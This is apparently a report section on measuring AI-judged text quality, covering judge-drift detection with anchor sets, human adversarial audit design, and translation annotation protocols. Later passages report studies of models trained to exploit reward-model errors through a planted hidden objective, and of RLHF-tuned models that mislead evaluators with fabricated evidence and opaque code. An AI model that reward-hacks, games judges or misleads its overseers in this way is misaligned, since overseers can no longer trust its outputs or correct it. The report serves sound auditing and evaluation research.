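Developers often update the system and the judge around the same time. If both versions of the judge are available, scoring the old and new text with each is the simplest way to separate the effects of the two updates. In an invented example, the reported average rises from 70 to 77 when both are updated.

| | Old judge | New judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system's text | 70 | 75 |
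| New system's text | 74 | 77 |

The system improved by 4 points on the old judge's scores and by 2 on the new judge's. The rest of the 7-point rise, either 3 or 5 points, comes from the change of judge. There is no single correct way to divide the total, so the developer should report both improvement figures.

This comparison isn't possible when a provider replaces the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to detect such a replacement with a fixed anchor set that people have already scored. Li calls the change "judge drift", but *PromptOps* (2026) uses the same term for an unchanged judge that agrees less with people as the cases change.

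In Li's main setup, the current judge scores one of 200 anchors after every fifth live text. The developer tracks the gap between that score and the anchor's human label. An update to the system cannot alter the anchors or their labels, so a lasting change in the average gap means the judge has changed. A second monitor checks for falls in the scores of live text.

If only the live monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the alarm to a change in the system. If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of texts after the live monitor does, it attributes the alarm to a change in the judge. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of live text, so the live monitor may raise an alarm first.

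Checking the scores repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check has a 64% chance of at least one over 20 independent checks. Li reran an ordinary test on a moving window of recent scores each time the judge scored another anchor. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

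An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer looks and whenever they decide to stop. Li's test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and after each anchor

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (baseline gap − current gap)),

where the gap is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the baseline is its average before monitoring began. The stake, λ, can depend only on earlier anchors. This version of the bet makes money if the judge becomes stricter, and reversing the sign detects a more lenient judge.

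If the judge has not changed, each bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 100 is then at most 1%. For assistant replies, Li ran ten sets of bets, covering rises and falls on five scoring criteria, and raised the alarm when any of them reached 100, so the total chance of a false alarm was at most 10%.

### How well attribution worked

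Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 texts, built from stored scores of assistant replies and Reddit summaries. The judge changed after the first 300 texts. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores on most criteria rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchor scores revealed the change in all 60 runs with assistant replies and in 50 of 60 with summaries. For the assistant replies, the alarm typically came about 500 texts after the change, by which time the judge had scored about 100 anchors.

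Attribution was harder when the same judge was given a stricter prompt, because this also lowered the scores of the live text. With a waiting period of 300 texts, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs with assistant replies and all 120 with summaries. With a waiting period of 50 texts, it did so in only 91 of the 120 runs with assistant replies.

Using too few anchors can cause the method to attribute a change in the judge to the system, which can be worse than missing the change. In a test with a large artificial change to the judge, Li scored one of 50 anchors after every twentieth text. The method then wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs with assistant replies, compared with none in the main setup. A team that trusted those results might have withdrawn a good update.

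The method also has limitations that more frequent checks would not fix. If the system and the judge change together, it reports only the judge's change, so the developer has to recalibrate and then test the system again. It combines anchors on all topics, so it may miss a change in how the judge scores just one topic, such as code. Because the live monitor detects only falling scores, a more lenient judge could hide a real decline in the system.

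The anchors also cannot identify overtuning. If a model learns to exploit an unchanged judge, the live scores rise and the anchor scores stay the same. The developer can conclude that the system has changed, but still needs new human labels for the live text to determine whether it has improved.

### Choosing anchors and keeping them current

An anchor set is useful only if changes in the judge affect the anchors much as they affect the live text. Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated Gemma's shift on the wider pool and understated the shift between the GPT versions. Mistral collapsed on proposals but not on code, which shows that an anchor set from one domain can miss a serious problem in another.

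An anchor set collected before tuning may contain none of the stock phrases or padding that the model has since learned. If a judge update changed only how those features are scored, the anchor scores would not reveal it. The developer can add recent outputs to the set, but should have the same judge score the old and new anchors before retiring any, so that scores on the two sets can be compared.

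The number of anchors should depend on the smallest change that matters. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays.

These recommendations are based on recent preprints and a small number of model families. Three open-weight upgrades and a few commercial ones show that a newer judge may be stricter, more lenient or unusable, but they are too few to show how often each happens. Sunkavalli accessed all 12 judges through one company's platform, so changes in how that platform ran the models could have contributed to the shifts. Li's "version bump" was a switch to a different class of model, and the method has not yet been tested on a real update that a provider made without notice.

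Human labels can also become outdated. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers rated research ideas in two waves, including one unchanged idea that they rated repeatedly. The paper warns against treating a single round of ratings as permanent truth. If people's standards have changed since they labelled the anchors, a judge whose standards have changed in the same way will appear to have become less accurate.

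## How human adversarial audits are designed

Routine rating can miss a rare fault, even with new human labels. If 99% of a system's texts deserve 80 out of 100 and 1% deserve 10, the average is 79.3, which few evaluations could distinguish from 80. In an adversarial audit, readers look for that 1%, especially the texts that the metric scored highly, and then try to work out what raised their scores.

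Many developers don't collect even routine human ratings. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 computational linguistics conferences and found that 55 reported no human evaluation.

### From a suspicion to a tested claim

Most of the techniques come from translation research, but auditors can use them on other kinds of text. As an invented example, take an assistant that answers cooking questions and whose scores from an AI judge have risen for three releases. An audit could go as follows:

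1. **Choose the texts.** The organiser collects replies that are likely to contain faults, along with some ordinary ones.
2. **Hide the scores and system names.** The readers don't know which replies the judge liked or which release wrote them.
3. **Read against a stated purpose.** Here, the question might be whether a beginner could cook the dish safely from the reply.
4. **Mark the faults.** Each reader highlights the problems and says how serious they are, before discussing them with anyone.
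5. **Form a hypothesis.** The organiser reveals the scores. The readers notice that many bad replies with high scores contain a statistic with no source, such as "73% of cooks get this wrong". They suspect that the judge rewards statistics whether or not they are true.
6. **Write or edit texts to test it.** The readers add an invented statistic to 40 replies, change nothing else, and have the judge score both versions.
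7. **Confirm on a fresh sample.** The readers draw new replies, check whether unsupported statistics still go with high scores, and compare replies with and without them.

Hiding the scores matters because people tend to accept existing judgements. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators texts with errors already marked, and secretly added false marks to words that none of three earlier annotators had faulted. On average, the translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English texts and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. One translator kept 78.8% of them. A visible metric score might influence readers similarly, but the experiment tested only error marks.

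The ordinary replies serve a related purpose. If readers know that every text is a suspect, they may find fault with all of them.

An audit needs a stated purpose because a text can be good for one use and bad for another. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had professional translators rate English-to-Russian translations separately for accuracy and fluency. The results suggest that the best systems may now be more accurate than the human translation but less fluent. Someone checking a contract could therefore prefer the machine translation, while someone reading a novel for pleasure could prefer the human one.

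Editing one feature at a time separates its effect from the effects of features that usually appear with it, such as the humour that accompanies ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. But adding a sentence with a statistic also makes a reply longer, so readers need a third version where the added sentence is equally long but contains no statistic. If the sentence with the statistic raises the average score by 6 points and the one without it raises the score by 1, about 5 points come from the statistic itself.

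The readers can also write a useless reply full of statistics and see whether it outscores a good one. If it does, it proves that the metric has an error, as BLEURT's hotel review did, but the readers still need to find the same pattern in the model's own text.

The last step guards against coincidence. Readers who test 50 features of the text that are unrelated to the scores, each at the 5% significance level, should expect two or three to appear related.

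### Which texts to read

There are four common-sense ways to choose texts, and each can miss something.

| Selection | Useful for | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Estimating how common a defect is | Rare defects |
| Highest-scoring | Finding what the metric overrates most | Defects that raise the score only slightly |
| Largest gain since the last release | Finding habits that recent tuning has strengthened | Defects that the last release already had |
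| Largest disagreement between metrics | Finding errors specific to one metric | Errors that the metrics share |

The highest-scoring texts are a good place to look because, through regression to the mean, they are also the most overrated on average.

The organiser finds the largest gains by giving both releases the same prompts and comparing the scores reply by reply. Some of these gains will come from prompts where the old release happened to write a poor reply. Comparing two metrics requires a common scale, such as each text's rank on each metric. For translations chosen with COMET, an auditor could start with those where COMET rose and chrF fell, though some of these will probably be good paraphrases.

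The choice of texts makes a large difference to the amount of reading. If a share p of texts has a defect, the chance of seeing at least one case in n random texts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of including at least one text with a given defect, an audit needs a random sample of about 3/p texts, where p is the share of texts with the defect and is small. That means about 3,000 texts if the defect occurs in 0.1% of them, and about 300 if it occurs in 1%. If targeted sampling raises the share to 10%, 29 texts are enough.

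When a metric strongly overrates a defect, auditors can find it by reading fewer replies if they target the highest-scoring ones. For example, if 100 replies in a pool of 100,000 (0.1%) have the defect, and all 100 are among the 1,000 highest-scoring replies, then 10% of that group are defective. An auditor who reads 29 replies from the group has about the same chance of finding a case as one who reads 3,000 from the whole pool.

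These numbers hold only if readers notice the defect whenever they see it. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested annotators' attention by replacing part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators marked the damage 56% of the time with the simpler of two protocols and 76% with the more detailed one. At a 56% detection rate, finding a defect present in 1% of texts would take about 530 random texts instead of 300. Readers may miss a plausible invented statistic even more often than they miss random words.

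A targeted sample finds defects but doesn't estimate how common they are. Three bad replies among 29 high-scoring ones don't mean that 10% of all replies are bad. In the example above,

overall rate = 1% × rate in the top group + 99% × rate elsewhere.

A 10% rate in the top group contributes only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. The rest depends on replies nobody has read. If the auditor also reads 300 random replies from outside the top group and finds no defects, the rate there is probably below 1%. The overall rate would then be between about 0.1% and 1.1%.

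### How many pairs to compare

Showing that the judge rewards statistics doesn't show that readers dislike them. To test this, readers can compare pairs of replies that differ only in the suspected artifact, without knowing the hypothesis or the scores. If they truly prefer the version with the artifact a share p of the time, the number of pairs needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p))².

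The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. It takes about 780 pairs to detect a 45% preference for the version with the artifact, compared with the 50% expected if the artifact makes no difference. A 35% preference takes about 85 pairs.

A small comparison can therefore confirm serious harm but not rule out slight harm. If readers truly prefer the optimised text 45% of the time, a comparison of 85 pairs would produce a significant result only about 15% of the time. The calculation also assumes that choices are independent and that each has a clear winner. If readers see no difference in a fifth of the pairs and the auditor drops those, getting 780 usable choices takes about 980 pairs.

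### Three ways to mark faults

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a procedure in which people mark translation errors. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) adapted it to machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Annotators highlight each error and assign it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error usually adds 5 penalty points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. Text too garbled to mark adds 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and found that 5 gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart.

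For example, the German sentence "Sie haben gestern das Treffen wieder verschoben" means that "they", or a formal "you", postponed the meeting again yesterday. If a system translates it as "He postponed the meeting again yesterday", an MQM annotator might mark "He" as a major mistranslation, which carries a 5-point penalty.

In error span annotation (ESA), which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues introduced, annotators still highlight errors and mark their severity but don't categorise them. An annotator might mark "He" as a major error and then score the whole translation 60 out of 100. Researchers rank systems by this overall score because counting errors can exaggerate a single mistake. In one of their examples, a system translated "entered" in "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for putting something in. This also made the auxiliary verb wrong, so the annotator marked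 two errors but still gave the translation 70.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a side-by-side version of ESA. The annotator sees several translations of the same document at once and marks and scores each one. For example, the annotator might see "He postponed the meeting" next to one translation with "They" and another with "You", which makes the error in the first easier to spot. Scores go up in steps of 5, with a description for each range. A translation scoring 85 or more needs little or no proofreading, and one scoring 20 or less needs complete retranslation.

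In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, showing annotators three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per segment (roughly a paragraph) from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. Appearing beside stronger translations lowered a translation's score by only about half a point on average. But annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so they may have saved some of the time by marking less thoroughly. Less thorough marking matters more in an audit, where the aim is to find faults, than in a ranking.

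Annotators also mark the same fault more consistently when they read two texts side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MQM on Chinese-to-English translations. Annotators marked errors shared by two translations consistently 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 67% when they saw them together. An auditor comparing an original text with an edited copy needs this consistency, since most of the faults will be in both. Asking annotators only which translation was better cost about a third less than MQM, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the worse one.

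### Who reads, and for how long

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to human and machine translations from the 2020 translation competition. They also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations from 0 to 6. The table gives some of the largest changes in rank. Each comparison included ten translations, except that the competition had rated only nine of the Chinese-to-English ones.

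| Translation | Competition | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, second human version | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese to English, DiDi_NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chinese to English, THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

With MQM, all the human translations ranked above all the machine ones. For Chinese to English, the competition's ranking was negatively correlated with the MQM ranking. This may be partly because the competition's crowd workers had compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese source.

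The middle two columns are fairer to compare because both groups used the same scale. The professionals' simple scores produced nearly the same ranking as MQM, so much of the change came from who did the rating, not from the method of marking errors. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. That would explain why they ranked the paraphrase low, since its writers deliberately avoided the usual wording.

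Most of the automatic metrics tested agreed with the MQM ranking better than the competition's human ratings did. An audit by non-expert readers could therefore be less reliable than the metric it is supposed to check.

Later researchers tried to reduce the cost. In tests by Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, annotators typically took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and the MQM specialists earned twice as much per hour. Both protocols ranked 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier, more thorough MQM study. There is weaker evidence that ESA annotators agree with each other more than MQM annotators do, because agreement between MQM annotators was measured across two studies with different interfaces. When the same people repeated their work two months later, one of the two correlations between their old and new scores was higher for MQM.

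Popov and colleagues gave 13 professional translators as much time as they wanted and a more detailed protocol than the competition's ESA, with five levels of severity. The translators took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment for each system and marked 4.66 errors per segment, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the competition's annotators. Another group used ESA but had to meet stricter language requirements than the competition's annotators. They took 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34 errors, which suggests that the choice of annotators can matter more than the protocol. The study covers only one language pair, and more marks don't necessarily mean more real errors. Still, scores based on the professionals' marks separated all eight systems, while those based on the competition's marks separated them into only four groups.

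Targeted sampling makes such careful reading practical. At 6.3 minutes each, 300 random texts would take about 32 hours to read. Reading 29 targeted ones would take about three hours, roughly the time needed to read 300 texts at 34 seconds each.

Even professionals often disagree about which words are wrong. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared repeated MQM annotations of the same translations using F1, a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.51 when any overlap between two marks counted as a match, but 0.33 for minor errors and 0.10 on which segments had no errors.

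Agreement was better in *LQM* (2026), where two annotators' marks had an F1 of 0.76 when compared character by character. The F1 fell to 0.44 when the marks had to start and end at the same place, and to 0.39 when the error type and severity also had to match. An auditor should therefore check whether two readers faulted the same passage, without requiring identical marks.

A second reading also finds errors that the first missed. When Riley and colleagues asked translators to review their own marks, they marked additional errors equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. Translators reviewing someone else's marks added 55% to 59%. Readers in an audit can get both benefits by working independently first and then reviewing each other's marks.

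### Correcting metric scores with a few human labels

Ranking whole systems takes far more labels than finding a defect. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable MQM ranking needed 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Combining a small random set of human labels with metric scores for many more texts can reduce the number needed. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) call this prediction-powered evaluation.

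Suppose that two releases answer the same prompts, and define the new release's lead on a prompt as its score minus the old release's score. Then

estimated human lead = λ × (average metric lead on unlabelled prompts) + average of (human lead − λ × metric lead) on labelled prompts.

The constant λ sets the metric's weight in the estimate. In an invented example, the metric gives the new release an average lead of 6 points on 1,800 unlabelled prompts. On another 200 prompts, chosen at random, people give it a lead of 1 point and the metric gives it 5. With λ = 1, the estimate is 6 + (1 − 5) = 2 points. With λ = 0.5, it is 3 + (1 − 2.5) = 1.5 points. With λ = 0, the metric has no effect and the estimate is the human result of 1 point.

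For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the metric is biased. The metric's average lead should be the same on both random sets, so the two metric terms cancel on average. They still help, because they correct for a labelled set that happens to contain unusually easy or hard prompts. When there are many more unlabelled prompts than labelled ones and λ has its best value,

share of human labels saved ≈ (correlation between human and metric leads)².

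A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, and one of 0.3 saves only 9%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six datasets from the 2022 to 2024 translation competitions. The 95% confidence intervals based only on an AI judge contained the true lead in human ratings only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined the AI judge with human labels contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those based on human labels alone. With few labels, the standard version of the test can raise too many false alarms, so they also provide a version that doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

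The method requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the texts under evaluation. An auditor can't reuse labels from the highest-scoring texts, because the metric overrates those texts most and a correction based on them would be too large.

Labels collected before heavy tuning usually cause the opposite error, an overestimate of quality. In the earlier invented record of four releases, release 4 had a metric score of 81 and a human rating of 63. A developer who subtracted the 8-point gap between metric score and human rating at release 1 would estimate release 4's quality at 73, which is 10 points too high.

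Gao, Sicilia and Shi didn't test outdated labels, but the problem follows from the formula, because old labels measure the metric's error on old text. Scoring more unlabelled texts would make the estimate more precise without moving it closer to 63. After heavy tuning, the developer needs human labels for a new random sample, even if the metric itself hasn't changed.

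## What human audits have caught and missed

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, organised an adversarial audit of e-rater, its essay-scoring program, by inviting writers to fool it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) concluded that the program might score essays inaccurately if a high-stakes test relied on it alone.

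ETS owned the program, so it could act on what the writers found. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), in a short chapter also called *Stumping e-rater*, reported that later versions flag essays of the kind that had exposed the problem. But a flag only catches a weakness that someone has already found. Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* describes a program that writes incoherent essays with features that scoring programs count as signs of good writing. A student could use the same trick to get a high score, and it worked on several scoring programs. In 2018, ETS researchers reported a new check that identifies BABEL's essays. Recognising one program's output is much easier than judging whether an essay makes sense, which a human reader can usually do within a paragraph.

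### Nonsense that GPT models rated highly

AI judges can also overrate incoherent prose. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the literary quality of short passages out of 10. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), he started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made the passage increasingly far-fetched by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon.

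One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum" (an eschaton is the end of the world). The models rated it highly, and they consistently preferred nonsense even with their reasoning mode on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed the models' assessment of it, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

Anyone who can use the models can run such a test, because it needs only prompts and scores. Heilig's work had not been peer reviewed when the article appeared. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved, told AFP he wasn't sure that people are very different. Checking his point would require human readers to rate the same passages. They would probably rate the eschaton passage lower than the plain one, but some of the milder versions may be a matter of taste.

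In August 2025, after a similar experiment, Heilig argued that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other language models would rate highly, whether or not people found it coherent. The ratings show that training a model on another model's judgements could produce nonsense, but not that OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way. A model that learned to write and to judge from much the same data might produce florid prose and rate it highly even if no judge was used to train it. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to compare how its rewards scored florid and plain answers to the same task, as it did with the creature words.

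Heilig also noticed that GPT had started calling some of his published test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them, but the phrases might also have entered the training data through articles about his work. Either way, they no longer show how the model judges nonsense it hasn't seen, so auditors should keep some of their examples unpublished.

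### Four teams and a planted objective

Heilig had only the models' answers to work from, and could find a bad preference but not its cause. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a cause of odd behaviour in a model and tested whether auditors could find it. They trained the model on invented documents describing errors in reward models, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began exploiting others that appeared only in the documents.

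Four teams examined the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all worked out that it had read about what reward models score highly and had learned to write that way. Their methods included searching the training data, using unusual prompts to provoke revealing answers, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it didn't find the objective.

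This is encouraging for developers, who have the weights and the data, but discouraging for outside auditors of commercial assistants. However, only one team had restricted access, and it may also have been less skilled or less lucky. The other teams also had invented documents to find, whereas a real reward model's errors aren't usually described in the training data. Marks and colleagues later compared eight auditing techniques, but the investigators in that follow-up already knew the objective, which makes a clue much easier to recognise.

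### Readers who recognise machine-written text

Most outside auditors have only the text to work from. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) measured how much a careful reader can tell from it. They took articles from American newspapers and magazines, had language models write counterparts from the same headlines, and asked people which were which.

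Five people who often used language models for writing judged whether 300 articles were written by a human or a machine, and their majority vote was wrong on only one. Four people who didn't use the models for writing recognised 57% of the machine-written articles, but they also attributed about 52% of the human ones to a machine, so they were close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers. Organisers therefore can't choose auditors by their stated confidence, and should first test them on texts of known origin.

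Russell and colleagues identified their first experienced reader by a near-perfect score on an early batch of articles, which could have been luck. They then recruited four more people with similar habits, who did about as well on the same batch. All five went on to read new articles.

The majority vote was more reliable than any one reader. If each of five readers is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 99% of the time. On 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, four of the readers caught between 27 and 30. The fifth caught only five because he or she took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, but the majority still caught 29.

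The readers explained each decision, mentioning vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and originality in 24%. Tuning can affect the same kinds of features by producing stock phrases and decorative language, but the study didn't test whether tuning had caused what the readers noticed.

Four of the five readers also made no comment on the models' choice of names, although Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They had plenty of chances to notice, since each batch contained 30 machine-written articles. An article that quotes someone called Sarah is not odd by itself, but a program that counted names across the articles would have found the pattern at once.

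Some clues that readers notice can improve an automatic check. Russell and colleagues compiled readers' clues into a written guide for GPT-4o. GPT-4o recognised 17 of the 30 o1-pro articles without the guide and 24 with it. Its false alarms on 30 human articles rose from one to two.

Auditors need to ask about quality separately from authorship, because readers who recognise machine-written text don't necessarily find it worse. An experienced reader may dislike a phrase that the intended audience enjoys. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reviews several studies in which people preferred machine-written text. Raters preferred short stories written entirely by a language model to stories with some human passages, and they judged ChatGPT's answers to medical questions better and more empathetic than physicians'. In another study, people preferred machine-written poems because they were easier to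 understand, and often took their preference as a sign that a person had written them.

Experienced readers may also overlook signs of machine writing when nobody has asked them to look. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* discusses stories that won prizes in 2026 and that Pangram, a commercial detector, classified as AI-generated. One author's agency maintains that the work is the author's own, and the prize's organisers were still investigating. If Pangram is right, the juries, who were reading for literary merit, either missed the signs or didn't mind them. Pangram's classification isn't proof, since it wrongly flagged about 2% of the human-written articles in Russell and colleagues' tests.

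### When tuned text misleads its readers

Russell and colleagues didn't check whether the articles were accurate. A reader who spots every stock phrase might still believe a false statement, and tuning on human approval could make false statements more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to measure this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of tuning a chat assistant on people's preferences.)

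In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Wen and colleagues tuned it in separate runs on two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs, and its reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

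People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the original or the tuned model. Thirty-five readers had three minutes to judge each answer. They could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

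In the table, approval is the share of outputs that people judged correct, and its gain is in percentage points. The error rate covers all their judgements.

| Task and reward | Gain in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model for arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
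| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

The models hardly became more correct in any of the three runs. Lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' mistakes. They spent the full three minutes on answers from both models, and slightly longer on the tuned model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the run, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the tuned model. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the increase in errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

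The readers weren't a strong check even before tuning. Readers of answers were already wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the language model was tuned on the reward model for arguments, they were wrong more than half the time.

More readers would not have solved this. Suppose each of five readers independently has a 65% chance of accepting any wrong answer. A majority would then accept it 76% of the time, compared with 33% at the earlier individual rate of 41%. Voting made Russell and colleagues' readers more accurate because each was usually right, but it makes errors more common when each reader is usually wrong.

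### How the readers went wrong

Both the original and the tuned model invented evidence, but the original's was often irrelevant or made no sense, while the tuned model's fitted its argument. When asked about the effect of redirecting money to open access journals, the tuned model supported the wrong option with quotations full of named researchers, dates and sums of money. One reader agreed with it because of the statistics. The tuned model also contradicted itself less. The original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot.

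In one programming problem, both models wrote incorrect programs. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, and the tuned model's passed 26.8%. But the original model's program was divided into clear parts, so evaluators could easily find the mistake. The tuned model's program was a tangle of loops and conditions, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, and the program passed all of them.

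The reward probably helps to explain this. Wen and colleagues designed it to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The evaluators' later judgements correlated more strongly with the reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). So the evaluators were applying much the same check that training had already rewarded. This is like metric interference, with a human evaluator in place of the second metric.

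Wen and colleagues also trained models on a better reward, true correctness, using the answer key for the questions and every available test for the programs. People judged a random 160 of the original 250 questions and problems. The models became more correct, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before. So a more accurate reward reduces the problem, but there is no answer key for a short story or for most of the advice that people ask of a chat assistant.

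Examining the model's internal activity didn't help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. This kind of probe can almost perfectly identify faulty code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own tuned model. The model's activity may still have contained signs of the errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a probe can fail because what it learned on one task doesn't carry over to another.

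### A dispute about the training

After examining the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training caused much of the effect. They accept that tuning on human approval can reward misleading text, but they dispute Wen and colleagues' claim that an ordinary training procedure produced it here.

In the question-answering runs, the reward models had no access to the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text off after about 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to answer the questions.

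Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the whole story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. In another run, they kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning but withheld the story, as in the original study. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

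Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing information fully explains the original result, but the second run doesn't support that, since withholding the story again didn't bring back the decline. Access to the story did make a large difference to accuracy in that run. The decline may have disappeared because of the newer model or the reasoning, which they didn't test separately. A reward that rises while accuracy stays at chance would still be overtuning. They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether people would have accepted more wrong answers from either of their models.

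A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's group, who say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long source. But the readers in their own study did have the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was standing in for. In the group's favour, the model trained on the answer key did become more accurate, which suggests that the shortened stories still gave it something to learn from.

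The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Even so, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. For the questions, it is reasonable to conclude that tuning made wrong answers more convincing in this setup, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to the effect in a commercial assistant.

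Chandna and colleagues also found an artifact that Wen's group hadn't known about. When they repeated the original training, the tuned models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The starting model that Wen's group had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. Even careful readers are unlikely to notice this if they judge one answer at a time, but they could find it in seconds by counting the letters.

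### What readers notice and what they have to check

Readers are quickest to notice faults they can see without outside information, such as incoherence, empty imagery and overused words, and an experienced reader can often point to the exact phrase. Padding is also fairly easy to see. Russell and colleagues' readers commented on clarity, including over-explanation and irrelevant detail, in about a fifth of their explanations. Tics become obvious when the reader has seen many texts from the same model, as with the OpenAI researcher who first noticed the goblins. Counting is more reliable than reading when the repeated feature is as ordinary as a common name or the letter B.

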